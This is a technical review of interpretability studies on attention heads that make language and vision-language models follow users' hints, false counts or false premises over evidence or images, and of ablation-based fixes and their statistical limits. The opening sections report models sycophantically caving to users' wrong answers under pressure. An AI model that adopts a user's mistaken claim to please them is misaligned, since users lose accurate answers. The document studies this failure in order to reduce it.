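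Accuracy when the user was right hardly changed (97.3% before and 97.8% after), but this is weak evidence that the method avoids the trade-off. He and colleagues tested only questions that the model already answered correctly without help, so a correct hint could hardly improve accuracy. Even on these questions, blocking the user's opinion completely lowered accuracy to 92.9%. Correct hints raised Gemma's accuracy from 57% to 98%, mostly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. The new method still reduces attention to the user's opinion whether or not the opinion is correct.

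Sun and colleagues instead trained a small correction to the heads that copy an option. It raised accuracy by 12 to 41 percentage points in four models when a passage argued for a wrong answer, and it preserved about 95% to 96% of correct decisions on neutral prompts. These figures don't measure whether the corrected models can still learn from a passage that argues for the right answer.

Training can produce the same problem. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained models to keep their correct answers when users pushed back, then tested whether the models would still correct a wrong answer after reading a reference note. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama-3.1-8B gave in to pressure 32.9 percentage points less often after training, but it also corrected its mistakes 53.7 points less often. On questions about obscure people and things,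 the same kind of training reduced giving in by 41.9 points and increased correction by 9.6, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

Ma and colleagues suggest that yielding and correction are hard to separate because they share components. Of the 50 heads that mattered most for each behaviour, 26 to 35 were the same, compared with about 2 expected by chance in Llama-3.1-8B and 9 in Gemma-3-4B. But their score measures a head's effect on the choice between a right and a wrong answer, so heads that affect answers in general would rank highly for both. The heads that first detect pressure and evidence could still be different. When Ma and colleagues removed the shared part of the two steering directions, the number of settings that improved correction without increasing yielding rose from 5 to 10 out of 36.

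A model that seems less sycophantic may just be less likely to adopt anyone's suggestions. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), Shapira, Cheng and Orgad measured how often models adopted an answer suggested by a user or by a more reliable source, when half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the more reliable source's answer 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Prompts and steering meant to reduce sycophancy lowered the rates for the user and the more reliable source together, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90.

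Reasoning before answering helps most when the model can check the hint. When Tulu-3-8B reasoned first, its rate of caving to the hint fell from 84% to 10% on arithmetic, but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions.

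## Heads that make a model follow the prompt against the image

A prompt-induced hallucination occurs when a vision-language model repeats a false detail from the prompt that the image contradicts, such as the wrong number of flowers. The model should ignore the prompt's count here because the picture settles the answer. It is harder to say when a model should ignore a user's hint on a knowledge question, because the hint may be right when the model is wrong. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues traced prompt-induced hallucinations to between three and ten heads in each of three models.

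Models also make this mistake on tasks other than counting. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, asked models about objects that would suit a scene but weren't in it, such as a cap in a picture of a baseball game. Asked directly whether such an object was there, Qwen2-VL-7B answered correctly 87% of the time. When the question took the object for granted ("What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?"), the model rejected the false assumption only 59% of the time, often describing an object it could correctly report as absent when asked directly.

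### The counting experiment

Rudman and colleagues studied LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, open models with about seven billion parameters each. They used pictures of two to nine objects from the CountBench dataset. They first asked "How many [objects] are there in the image?" and kept only the pictures that the model counted correctly, which left 336 to 351 of 437, depending on the model. Then they asked the model to describe one to five more objects than the picture showed, in prompts that gave the number as a digit. A simple program took the first number in each reply as the model's answer, skipping negated ones such as "there are not eight".

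The models often invented details to fit the false number. In another test, where the prompts overstated the number by much more, Qwen2-VL described two glasses of wine as 52 glasses arranged in 13 rows and 4 columns.

When the picture had two to four objects, the models followed the prompt about 20% to 40% of the time, mostly when the prompt overstated the count by one. With more than four objects, the rate rose to as much as 80% to 90%, and the size of the overstatement hardly mattered. LLaVA-OneVision followed the prompt somewhat less often than the other two models when the overstatement was very large.

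The models' lower confidence in larger counts is at most part of the explanation. On the neutral question, the probability of the true count drops from five objects upwards, while the probabilities of neighbouring numbers rise. But across individual prompts, the correlation between these probabilities and following the prompt was only 0.46 in Janus-Pro, 0.37 in Qwen2-VL and 0.10 in LLaVA-OneVision. Even the strongest of these corresponds to only about a fifth of the variation.

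The larger counts are also less convincing as examples of over-attention. The models counted only 48% to 56% of the seven-object pictures correctly, so some of these pictures probably passed the filter because of lucky guesses. If a model can barely tell how many objects there are, the prompt isn't overriding better evidence. The pictures with two to four objects are clearer examples, because the models counted 85% to 91% of them correctly.

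The same difficulty affects evidence from newer models. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) asked models to count the errors in 123 passages of text. When the prompt stated a count two higher than the true one, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reported that number every time. Without a stated count, it overshot by 7.3 errors on average, so the wrong number made its answers more accurate.

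### Finding the heads

To find the heads responsible, Rudman and colleagues applied mean ablation to one head at a time and measured how often the reply changed from the prompt's number to the true count. They ranked the heads by this success rate, then switched off the top heads together:

| Heads switched off | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 49.0% | 38.9% | 31.2% |
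| Top 3 | 72.4% | 67.1% | 65.1% |
| Top 5 | 73.7% | 66.9% | 73.2% |
| Top 10 | 83.1% | 3.4% | 77.9% |

They settled on ten heads for LLaVA-OneVision and Janus-Pro and three for Qwen2-VL. Switching off ten heads in Qwen2-VL severely damaged its performance, probably because it disrupted the model's ability to write a reply at all. The individual scores did not predict this, since switching off each of the five extra heads alone had corrected 5% to 7% of replies.

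The table below shows how the models' replies to misleading prompts changed with the chosen heads turned off. The last row covers the neutral question, asked about all 437 pictures.

| | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply gives the prompt's number | 42.6% → 1.4% | 56.5% → 3.2% | 64.1% → 10.2% |
| Reply gives the true count | 45.7% → 77.8% | 37.7% → 70.7% | 30.5% → 70.9% |
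| Neither | 11.7% → 20.8% | 5.8% → 26.1% | 5.4% → 18.9% |
| Correct on the neutral question | 76.9% → 81.2% | 78.5% → 79.3% | 80.3% → 79.4% |

This is a large effect for so few heads, and it didn't make the models worse at counting. But the fall in the first row overstates the benefit. In Qwen2-VL, the prompt's number disappeared from 53% of replies, while the true count appeared in only 33% more. The other replies gave a different wrong number or no number, even though the model had counted all of these pictures correctly when asked neutrally.

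Switching off random heads barely changed the results, so general disturbance isn't a good explanation. But how much a random control proves depends on the intervention. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) tested sets of 100 random heads in Qwen3-VL-8B. Forcing the heads to attend to one part of a picture had an effect on the answer that ranged from −0.34 to +0.84 across sets, on a scale from −1 to 1, so a single random set would be almost useless as a control. Blocking the random heads' attention to the image had almost no effect. Ablation is more like blocking, so the random control in the counting experiment is probably reliable, at least if it used heads from the same layers.

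The form of mean ablation is a more serious complication. Rudman and colleagues averaged each head's output over all the tokens in the same prompt, then used that average at every token. An image takes up several hundred tokens and the question perhaps a dozen, so the average mostly reflects the head's output at image tokens. Text tokens then receive something close to the head's typical output for the image. This substitution, rather than the loss of the false number, could cause some of the shift towards the true count. Averaging over text and image tokens separately, as Stöhr and colleagues did, would help distinguish the two effects.

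### Whether the heads were tested on new images

Rudman and colleagues don't describe a separate set of test pictures, so they probably chose which heads to switch off, and how many, using the same pictures they report results on.

Chance in selecting the heads can't explain much of the effect, however. The success rates for single heads match whole numbers of replies if the samples were 298 replies for LLaVA-OneVision, 383 for Qwen2-VL and 372 for Janus-Pro. With 383 replies, a success rate of 38.9% has a typical sampling error of about 2.5 percentage points. The first few heads on a list are almost certainly not there by luck, though the tenth may be.

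A bigger worry is that the heads might matter only for counting prompts. Testing this requires a different task rather than new counting pictures. Rudman and colleagues switched off the same heads while the models responded to prompts that named the wrong colour for an object, such as "Describe the purple banana" with a picture of a yellow one. The false colours were one to three steps from the true colour on a colour wheel.

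| | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply gives the false colour | 99.0% → 4.8% | 79.7% → 20.3% | 85.2% → 44.6% |
| Reply gives the true colour | 1.0% → 79.2% | 20.3% → 70.1% | 14.8% → 45.1% |
| Reply mentions no colour | 0% → 16.0% | 0% → 9.6% | 0% → 10.3% |

This is the best evidence that the heads do something more general than handle numbers, since the search never used colours. The transfer is much weaker in Janus-Pro, where the false colour still appeared in almost half the replies. Rudman and colleagues count replies that name no colour as successes. That is fair if the goal is to stop the model repeating something false, but those replies don't show that the model relied on the picture.

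The colour prompts also leave out the words "in the image", which the counting prompts included to make clear that the model wasn't being asked to imagine something. A user who attaches a picture of a banana and asks about "the purple banana" probably means the one in the picture, but the prompt is less explicit without those words.

### Layer 0 and the shared language model

The heads with the largest effects are surprisingly early. In all three models, the most influential head is in layer 0 (L0H3 in LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL, L0H20 in Janus-Pro). Layer 0 contains seven of the top ten heads in LLaVA-OneVision and five in Qwen2-VL, but only two in Janus-Pro, where a third is in layer 1 and the rest are in layers 8 to 14.

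A head in layer 0 works on the tokens' initial vectors, before the language model has combined any information from the text and the image. It must therefore act by changing what later layers receive, rather than by comparing the prompt's number with a count the model has already worked out. A study co-written by Bhimaraju and Varshney found that image tokens pass through the early layers of the language model largely unaltered, and it cites other work that places the key joint processing of image and text in the middle to late layers. This fits the suggestion by Rudman and colleagues that the number from the prompt starts to influence the model before the image does.

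LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL share a language model, Qwen2, but process images differently. Five of their top ten heads are the same (L0H3, L0H6, L0H11, L0H24 and L11H15), and L0H3 and L0H6 rank first and second in both models. Four of the shared heads are in layer 0, which contains seven of one model's top ten and five of the other's. Random draws of seven and five from that layer's 28 heads would share only 1.25 on average. The overlap is therefore good evidence that the heads come from the language model and kept a similar role when each model learned to process images.

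It also means the two models are not independent evidence about where such heads are. The heads are strongly concentrated in layer 0 in models built on Qwen2, but only weakly in Janus-Pro, which is built on a language model from DeepSeek.

Other studies disagree about where these heads are. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that, in five models, components linked to hallucination were concentrated in the early layers and at the two ends of the network. This is only loose support, because the study patched whole attention layers and MLPs, and its questions asked whether an object was present without claiming that it was. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found heads that push towards a false premise mainly in the middle and deep layers.

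### How the copying changed

If a picture shows two cats and the prompt says "Describe the 3 cats", a model can copy the prompt's wrong number, its digit format, or both. "There are three cats" copies only the number, "There are 2 cats" corrects the number but copies the format, and "There are 3 cats" copies both.

Before the ablation, a digit in a reply was almost always a sign of copying. Janus-Pro used a digit in 44.0% of its replies that contained a number, and nearly all of those 44.0% were wrong. Turning the heads off reduced the share of number replies that used a digit from 44.0% to 2.8% in Janus-Pro, from 28.5% to 4.5% in Qwen2-VL, and from 7.9% to 0.5% in LLaVA-OneVision.

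The models differed more when the number in the prompt was correct. Janus-Pro became less likely to write it as a digit and more likely to write it as a word. In Qwen2-VL, by contrast, the probability of the word fell by 32.6% and that of the digit rose by 13.6%. In LLaVA-OneVision, which rarely writes digits, the probability of the word fell by 18%.

Rudman and colleagues conclude that the ablation suppresses copying of the prompt's format in Janus-Pro, encourages it in Qwen2-VL and reduces every form of copying in LLaVA-OneVision. Qwen2-VL's colour replies also fit this conclusion, since the share that kept the prompt's wording rose from 40% to 54%, mostly with the correct colour. But its replies to the misleading counting prompts don't, since they used far fewer digits after the ablation. The format a model copies seems to depend on the task as well as the model, and the experiments don't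 explain why.

### Why the attention patterns explain little

The attention patterns of these heads can't account for the differences. L0H3, which both models built on Qwen2 inherit from it, is the top head in each. It attends mostly to text in one model and to both text and image in the other, but switching it off has a similar effect in both.

The attention of the rest of the model is more suggestive. With the heads off, the reply tokens attended more to the image in all three models. The largest increase in any one layer was 0.121 in LLaVA-OneVision (layer 2), 0.053 in Qwen2-VL and 0.037 in Janus-Pro. The paper's text places the increase in layer 22 for Qwen2-VL and layer 27 for Janus-Pro, but a figure caption reverses the two layers. Both are late layers, so the discrepancy matters mainly to anyone who wants to intervene there.

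More attention to the image is a plausible reason for the better answers, but it could also be a by-product, since anything that makes later heads attend less to the text will raise the image's share. The increases in image attention also don't match the benefits well, as Janus-Pro had the smallest increase and the largest gain in true counts. To test whether the extra attention matters, a researcher could keep the heads off but hold the later layers' attention to the image at its original level.

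### What the side-effect tests could detect

Heads that copy false numbers may also copy things the user wants copied. When Rudman and colleagues asked the models to copy from the prompt, switching off the heads lowered Qwen2-VL's success rate from 100% to 96% and did not change the other two models' success rates. They don't report how many prompts they used, but the scores are consistent with about 100. With that many prompts, four failures are compatible with a true failure rate of about 1% to 10%, and a model with no failures could still have a true failure rate of 3%.

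They also ran two broader benchmarks and concluded that the ablation doesn't harm general performance. The first, *MM-Vet* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), has 218 open-ended questions about 200 images, covering abilities such as reading text, general knowledge and arithmetic. GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 1, and its grades vary slightly when it regrades the same answers. The second, POPE, comes from *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) and asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" The POPE scores are consistent with a test of about 300 questions.

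Tests of this size can rule out a collapse like the one caused by switching off ten heads in Qwen2-VL, but they could easily miss a real loss of two or three percentage points. If the ablation changed one answer in ten from right to wrong or the reverse, with no real effect on ability, chance alone could move the MM-Vet score by about 4 points in either direction and POPE accuracy by about 3.5.

Another limit of the tests is that a model could score well even if it had become worse at using true information from the user. A POPE question names an object without claiming that it is there, so the prompt never conflicts with the image and gives the model no detail to rely on. The same is true of the neutral counting question, which contains no number.

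Disabling these heads could also do harm. In LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL, they raised the probability of the right number, at least in word form, when the user supplied it. Losing this help may matter little when the model can count the objects on its own. It would matter more when the picture is blurred or the objects overlap, and the user knows how many there are.

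## Heads that push towards a false premise and heads that resist it

If a user shows a model a picture of a dog surfing and asks "What color is the ball?", the question falsely assumes there is a ball. A good answer says there isn't one, but many models name a colour. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and introduces MMMC, a benchmark of such questions. Jiang and colleagues used MMMC to look for two groups of heads in five open models: driving heads, which push the answer towards the false premise, and resisting heads, which push against it. Switching off the driving heads reduced the errors in all five models. These heads are in different layers from the ones that made models miscount waterlilies.

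### A score with a sign

To make their questions, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, edit ordinary questions about photos, replacing an object, an attribute or a relationship with one that the photo contradicts. A question might mention a red apple when the apple is green, or a cat on the table when the cat is on the floor. People then checked the results, which left 20,000 questions, including 2,000 for testing.

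Each picture therefore has a conflict question, with a false premise, and a clean question without one. Jiang and colleagues worked with missing objects first, because these allow two single-token answers, one that fits the premise and one that fits the picture. They call the difference between the two the hallucination advantage:

L = log P(premise's answer) − log P(picture's answer)

This is the same quantity as the d used for activation patching. To score a head, they ran the conflict question with that head's output replaced by its output from the clean question, and averaged the change over 256 pairs:

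I = average of [L(conflict) − L(conflict, head patched)]

Suppose L is 1.2 on a conflict question. If patching one head lowers L to 0.9, that head scores 0.3 on the question and counts as a driving head. If patching another raises L to 1.4, that head scores −0.2 and counts as a resisting head.

The labels describe a head's effect in this comparison, and Jiang and colleagues say they assume nothing about what the head computes. This caution is justified because the two questions also differ in subject. A head that just passes on that subject would carry "ball" in one run and "dog" in the other, so it could get a high driving score even though the model needs it for ordinary questions.

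Some heads do seem to work as relays of this kind. In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models a picture and a passage that contradicted it. They patched in each head's output from a run with only the picture, then from a run with only the passage, and looked for heads that moved the answer towards whichever source had supplied the output. Shifting these heads' attention towards the picture or the passage steered the answers in either direction. Such a head could count as pushing towards a false premise or resisting it, depending on which source's information it was carrying.

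### What the equation patches

Jiang and colleagues call their method path patching, but the equation they print describes activation patching. In path patching, as Wang and colleagues define it, the researcher traces one head's effect on a chosen recipient while the other heads keep their original outputs. The equation for I and the accompanying text describe only replacing one head's output and measuring the final answer, without choosing a recipient or holding the other heads fixed. The code may do more than the paper describes.

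With activation patching, a head's score includes effects that pass through later heads, so adding up the scores of heads on the same route may count one effect twice. If the code instead froze the other heads, the scores would leave out those indirect effects, and early heads would probably look less important than they are.

### Many driving heads, a few strong resisting heads

In all five models, the driving scores add up to more than the resisting scores, on average 1.51 times as much. The resisting scores are also more concentrated. The top five resisting heads account for 27.2% of the resisting total, while the top five driving heads account for 14.0% of the driving total. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this imbalance is one reason why the models follow the false premise instead of the picture.

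The first of these numbers mostly reflects the fact that false premises mislead the model. The model leans further towards the false answer on the conflict question than on the clean one, so replacing heads' outputs with clean ones should lower L overall. If the effects of single heads roughly add up, the driving total has to be larger than the resisting total, whatever the mechanism is.

The strongest resisting heads have somewhat larger effects than the strongest driving heads, but fewer weaker heads add to their effect. If the resisting scores sum to 1 and the driving scores to 1.51, the top five resisting heads contribute about 0.27 and the top five driving heads about 0.21.

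The lists are fairly stable. When Jiang and colleagues split their 256 pairs in half and ranked the heads on each half, the two top-30 lists overlapped by 79.6% for driving heads and 64.7% for resisting heads. Two random lists of 30 would overlap by about 4% on average in a model with 784 heads, such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

### Switching the two groups off

To test whether the scores predict what models write, Jiang and colleagues set the driving heads' outputs to zero during generation. They also tried replacing the outputs with averages, but the models' text became unstable. They chose the heads using only questions about missing objects, then also tested the effect of zeroing them on questions about attributes and relationships, and on SCI-SemanticConflict, a separate benchmark of questions with a substituted object. The table shows how often replies followed the false premise before and after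 the heads were zeroed.

| Model | Heads off | Objects | Attributes | Relationships | SCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28.8% → 22.5% | 55.4% → 48.4% | 56.9% → 47.4% | 64.0% → 48.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30 | 30.5% → 25.9% | 55.7% → 44.3% | 58.8% → 55.5% | 44.6% → 39.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 50 | 44.4% → 22.4% | 65.4% → 33.0% | 67.7% → 47.7% | 94.8% → 76.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 47 | 69.0% → 42.9% | 84.9% → 59.1% | 80.3% → 62.3% | 94.0% → 75.6% |
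| LLaVA-7B | 64 | 86.4% → 66.1% | 94.3% → 77.4% | 92.5% → 79.5% | 99.2% → 95.0% |

The rate fell in all twenty cases, so the heads respond to more than missing objects. But some of the changes are small. The percentages fit a test set with 371 relationship questions, and if that is the right number, the drop for Qwen3-VL is a net change of only 12 replies. The intervention also needed far more heads than the three to ten in the counting experiment, and it removed only 15% to 49% of the errors about missing objects.

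Random heads left the error rate close to its original level. This control is weaker than it could be, because Jiang and colleagues drew the random heads from all layers, while the driving heads are mostly in the middle and late layers. They also drew only five sets per model. In the rank test that Kadir and Sonntag use, even a result that beats all five random sets has a p-value of 1/6.

The resisting heads make a better control. They are also mostly in the middle and late layers, but switching them off made the models follow false premises more often. General damage to those layers would not explain why the two groups have opposite effects.

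When Jiang and colleagues switched off 30 heads from each group together, the error rate fell between the rates from switching off each set alone, and was often close to or above the original rate. This fits the idea that a few heads account for much of the resistance. But the comparison makes the resisting heads look more influential, because the top 30 heads account for a larger share of a group's effect when that effect is concentrated in a few heads than when it is spread across many.

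These figures measure only whether a reply follows the premise. A vague or garbled reply would also count as an improvement, so we need to know what happens to ordinary answers.

### Suppression only when a probe detects a conflict

Jiang and colleagues expected the driving heads to be useful on ordinary questions, so they designed a method called MACI that switches them off only when needed:

1. The model reads the prompt, and MACI averages the outputs of 40 resisting heads at the last token.
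2. A probe (a logistic regression trained on labelled examples) turns this average into an estimated probability that the question conflicts with the picture.
3. If the estimate is above a threshold, MACI sets the driving heads' outputs to zero. Otherwise it changes nothing.

A probe on the driving heads detects a conflict about as well as one on the resisting heads. Jiang and colleagues chose the resisting heads for detection so that they would not be probing the same heads they switch off.

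DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the replies, and Llama-3.3-70B judged them again as a check. The table gives the results for missing objects, with accuracy measured on the clean questions.

| Model | Follows false premise | Accuracy | Accuracy, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8% → 24.1% | 78.2% → 77.7% | 75.0% → 75.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5% → 26.4% | 74.7% → 74.6% | 72.4% → 70.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4% → 26.2% | 71.9% → 70.0% | 68.1% → 65.1% |
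| InternVL3-8B | 69.0% → 46.8% | 73.5% → 68.8% | 71.6% → 68.3% |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4% → 67.6% | 63.4% → 56.9% | 62.1% → 60.6% |

In every model, MACI reduced false-premise answers more than four earlier methods did. The closest result was in Qwen2.5-VL, where a method that contrasts the model's predictions for the real picture and a distorted one reached 25.1% but lowered accuracy by nine points.

How much MACI itself lowers accuracy is less certain. With the first judge, three models lost less than 2 points of accuracy and LLaVA-7B lost the most, at 6.5. With the second judge, LLaVA-7B lost only 1.5 points, while Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-NeXT lost more than 2. The reductions in false-premise answers were similar with both judges.

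Whether MACI is worth using depends on how often users ask misleading questions. By the first judge's figures for InternVL3, it prevents 22.2 false-premise answers per hundred conflict questions and loses 4.7 correct answers per hundred clean ones. If both kinds of error count equally, MACI helps when more than about one question in six contains a false premise. For LLaVA-7B, the threshold is about one in four.

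Even this may be too favourable, because a reply can avoid the false premise and still be poor. Jiang and colleagues also had a judge rate the quality of the answers from 0 to 4. The average fell slightly in four models (from 2.67 to 2.47 in InternVL3) and stayed the same in Qwen3-VL. Jiang and colleagues don't say whether the ratings cover conflict questions, clean questions or both.

The probe is another weak point. It ranks a conflict question above a clean one 89% to 95% of the time for questions about objects, but only 77% to 89% of the time for questions about attributes. It may also be detecting differences in style rather than conflict itself, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the conflict questions, while the clean ones probably come from the original dataset.

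On missing objects in MMMC, MACI achieved 86% of the reduction that came from keeping the driving heads switched off all the time. On SCI, the second benchmark, it achieved 63%, which suggests that the probe misses more conflicts there.

Pan and colleagues detect conflicts without a trained probe of this kind. They run the model once with only the picture and once with only the passage, and intervene more strongly when the two sets of predictions agree less. This method is harder to use on a question about a missing ball, because the false premise is part of the question and there is no separate passage to test.

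A related experiment suggests that strengthening the resisting heads, which might be gentler than silencing the driving ones, may have only a limited effect. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) studied pictures that defy expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They found heads that write the picture's answer into the output, but amplifying these heads corrected only 12% to 33% of the cases where the model had answered from expectation.

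### Why some studies find early heads and others late ones

In the counting experiment in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, the most influential head was in layer 0 in all three models. Jiang and colleagues found both of their groups of heads mostly in middle and late layers. The two studies used different models, but Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL are closely related, so the choice of models probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

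The contrast is sharper in a third study, *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the counting study and uses the recoloured objects on which that study tested its early heads. The researchers showed five models a picture of an object such as a blue strawberry and asked either what colour it is in the picture or what colour strawberries usually are. The models did much worse on the second question, giving the usual colour only 18% to 56% of the time and mostly reporting the colour in the picture.

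Lietzow and colleagues patched each head between the two questions and identified 2.5% to 4.8% of heads as important. Switching off the heads that promote the requested kind of answer changed 68% to 96% of the answers from memory, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers from the picture. The earliest of these heads is in layer 13 of 32, and most are in the second half of the network. Here the picture conflicts with the model's memory rather than with a false prompt, so these may not be the heads Jiang and colleagues found. But neither the research group nor the use of pictures can explain why one study found early heads and the other late ones.

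The token position of the intervention is a more likely cause. Lietzow and colleagues patched only the last token, where the model is about to answer, and note that this may underestimate components that act earlier in the sequence. In the eleven models that Vankadaru and DuTell studied, evidence from the picture reached the answer position between 53% and 74% of the way through the layers, so a search at that position will tend to find heads around that depth or later. Jiang and colleagues don't say which tokens they patched, but the last one is a natural choice when two questions can differ in length. The counting study, by contrast, replaced a head's output at every token, including the false number.

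Work on text-only models supports this explanation. Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, asked Llama-2 questions with a false premise, such as why Einstein won the 1920 Nobel Prize in Physics (he won the 1921 prize). The most influential heads in the 7-billion-parameter model were mainly in the first half of the layers. Yuan and colleagues then zeroed five heads, but only at the tokens of the false detail. On questions about films, the share of replies containing the true fact rose from 46.5% to 77.7%, while random heads left it at 46.2%. Early heads can thus do their damage at the false words themselves, where a patch at the last token would not reach. (Yuan and colleagues held the other heads fixed while scoring each one, so freezing heads doesn't necessarily hide early ones.)

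The way a study scores heads also affects which ones it finds. Removing heads, as the counting study did, can reveal a head that favours nearby text whatever it contains, while patching between two questions, as Jiang and colleagues did, can miss it. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) locates the heads that settle conflicts between picture and memory in the upper layers, but it reads heads' outputs directly as scores for answer words, which favours heads close to the model's output.

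The tasks also require different computations. A model can copy "four" into a description word for word, and a head that spreads the number early may be enough to cause the error. To reject a question about a ball that isn't in the picture, the model has to compare the question with the picture, which it can do only after processing both.

The early heads may therefore spread the premise, which the late heads then turn into an answer. A researcher could test this by switching off the early heads in one model and measuring whether the late driving heads' scores shrink on the same questions. If the scores stayed the same, the two groups would be separate causes of error, and suppressing one would leave the other in place.

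## Heads that favour written text over the image in captions

A model can name an object that isn't in the image even when the user's prompt contains nothing false. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models through Image-Guided Head Suppression*, Sarkar, Che and colleagues (2025) show LLaVA-1.5-7B describing two dogs on a bed, then adding a background chair that isn't in the picture. As a description gets longer, the context contains more of the model's own text, and some heads may draw on that text when they should draw on the image.

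The average attention weights fit this suspicion. In the deeper layers, less than 10% of the attention from caption words went to the image, although the image made up roughly 76% to 92% of the input. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) sought causal evidence by removing heads to find which ones were responsible.

### Finding the heads by removal

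Yang, Li and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 1,500 photos from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with labelled objects. They counted an object in a caption as hallucinated if it wasn't among the labels. They then kept the captions fixed, zeroed one component at a time, and measured how far the probability of each hallucinated word fell:

I = average of [P(word | intact model) − P(word | component off)]

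The attention parts of the layers had about 3.5 times the effect of the MLPs, despite having half as many parameters. This is weaker evidence against attention than it seems. Information from the image can reach the caption only through attention heads, so removing attention should make real objects less likely too. To allow for this, the researchers scored each head by a contrast:

C = I(hallucinated words) − I(correct words)

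A head that supports all object words equally scores zero. The 20 highest-scoring heads were mostly in the middle and later layers. Replacing head outputs with averages instead of zeros gave nearly the same ranking (rank correlation of 0.96).

These "hallucination heads" gave 4.75 times as much attention to the question and caption as to the image, while the heads at the other end of the ranking divided their attention fairly evenly. Their attention patterns were also closer to those in Vicuna-7B, the language model that LLaVA was built from. When both models read the same caption, the top hallucination head's patterns in the two models had a similarity of 0.84, compared with 0.63 for the head at the other end. When the researchers repeated LLaVA's training on images, the top three hallucination heads changed more slowly than the heads at the other end. The hallucination heads therefore probably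 favoured text before the model learned to process images.

### AD-HH and targeted fine-tuning

Scaling down the hallucination heads' attention to text reduced false objects, while scaling up their attention to the image did not. One likely reason is that extra image attention leaves in place whatever the head has already copied from the text. Removing the text attention at every step, however, made the captions worse, so Yang, Li and colleagues designed a more selective method called adaptive deactivation of hallucination heads (AD-HH):

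1. Before each new token, add up the attention that each of the 20 heads gives to the question and the caption so far.
2. If a head's total exceeds 0.4, set its attention to those tokens to zero for this step.
3. Otherwise, leave the head alone.

The published algorithm zeroes the weights after the softmax and doesn't mention renormalising the rest. If the code doesn't renormalise them, the benefit comes from removing attention to the text, not from extra attention to the image.

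Their second method, TF-HH, changes the heads permanently with 200 steps of fine-tuning, which takes less than 3% of the compute of LLaVA's training on images. The loss at each token is:

L = −log P(next token) + 2 Σₕ log Tₕ

Here Tₕ is the attention that head h gives to text, summed over 30 hallucination heads. The first term keeps the model writing good captions and the second penalises attention to text. (The training also adjusts the model's final output layer.)

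The researchers measured hallucination with CHAIR, which compares the objects named in a caption with the image's labels. It gives the share of captions with at least one false object and the share of named objects that are false. MiniGPT-4 is another open model with seven billion parameters.

| | No change | AD-HH | TF-HH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with a false object, LLaVA | 51.8% | 29.6% | 35.0% |
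| Named objects that are false, LLaVA | 13.3% | 8.0% | 8.7% |
| Captions with a false object, MiniGPT-4 | 40.6% | 35.2% | 32.0% |
| MM-Vet score, LLaVA | 31.4 | 34.3 | 32.5 |

The choice of heads matters. When 30 random heads in LLaVA were fine-tuned, 54.4% of captions contained a false object, slightly more than with no training. AD-HH was also less effective when heads were selected by I instead of C, lowering the share only to 41.8%.

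The benefit carried over to photos of objects that don't appear in COCO, where AD-HH lowered LLaVA's share from 43.2% to 35.6%. It may not carry over to other tasks, because *Intervene-All-Paths* reports that models rely on different pathways for different answer formats. The benefit was smaller in the largest models, such as a 34-billion-parameter LLaVA, whose share fell from 23.2% to 20.4%.

AD-HH raised the score on MME, a benchmark of perception and reasoning, from 1,792 to 1,812. Three students rated captions from 1 to 5 for fluency and descriptiveness. The average rating fell from 3.99 to 3.85 with AD-HH and was 4.01 with TF-HH. None of the paper's result tables includes caption length or recall (the share of labelled objects that a caption mentions).

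### Heads chosen by their attention weights

Finding heads that attend heavily to text takes much less work than removing 1,024 heads one at a time, but Yang, Li and colleagues warn that such attention is a symptom and doesn't reliably identify hallucination heads. For example, head L31H4 in LLaVA attends mostly to text but has no influence on hallucination, perhaps because it helps with fluency. Conversely, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* finds that text can dominate the choice of the next token even when the image receives attention. It therefore splits each head's output into an image part and a text part and estimates how each affects that token.

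Tang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important*, choose heads by attention weight. They call a head system-dominant if it gives more than 0.8 of its attention to the system prompt, and text-dominant if it gives more than 0.3 to the question and reply. The printed formula sums the weights over all text tokens, but these thresholds make sense only for an average. Some text-dominant heads attend almost entirely to the previous token. That pattern alone doesn't indicate a fault, since induction heads depend on previous-token heads.

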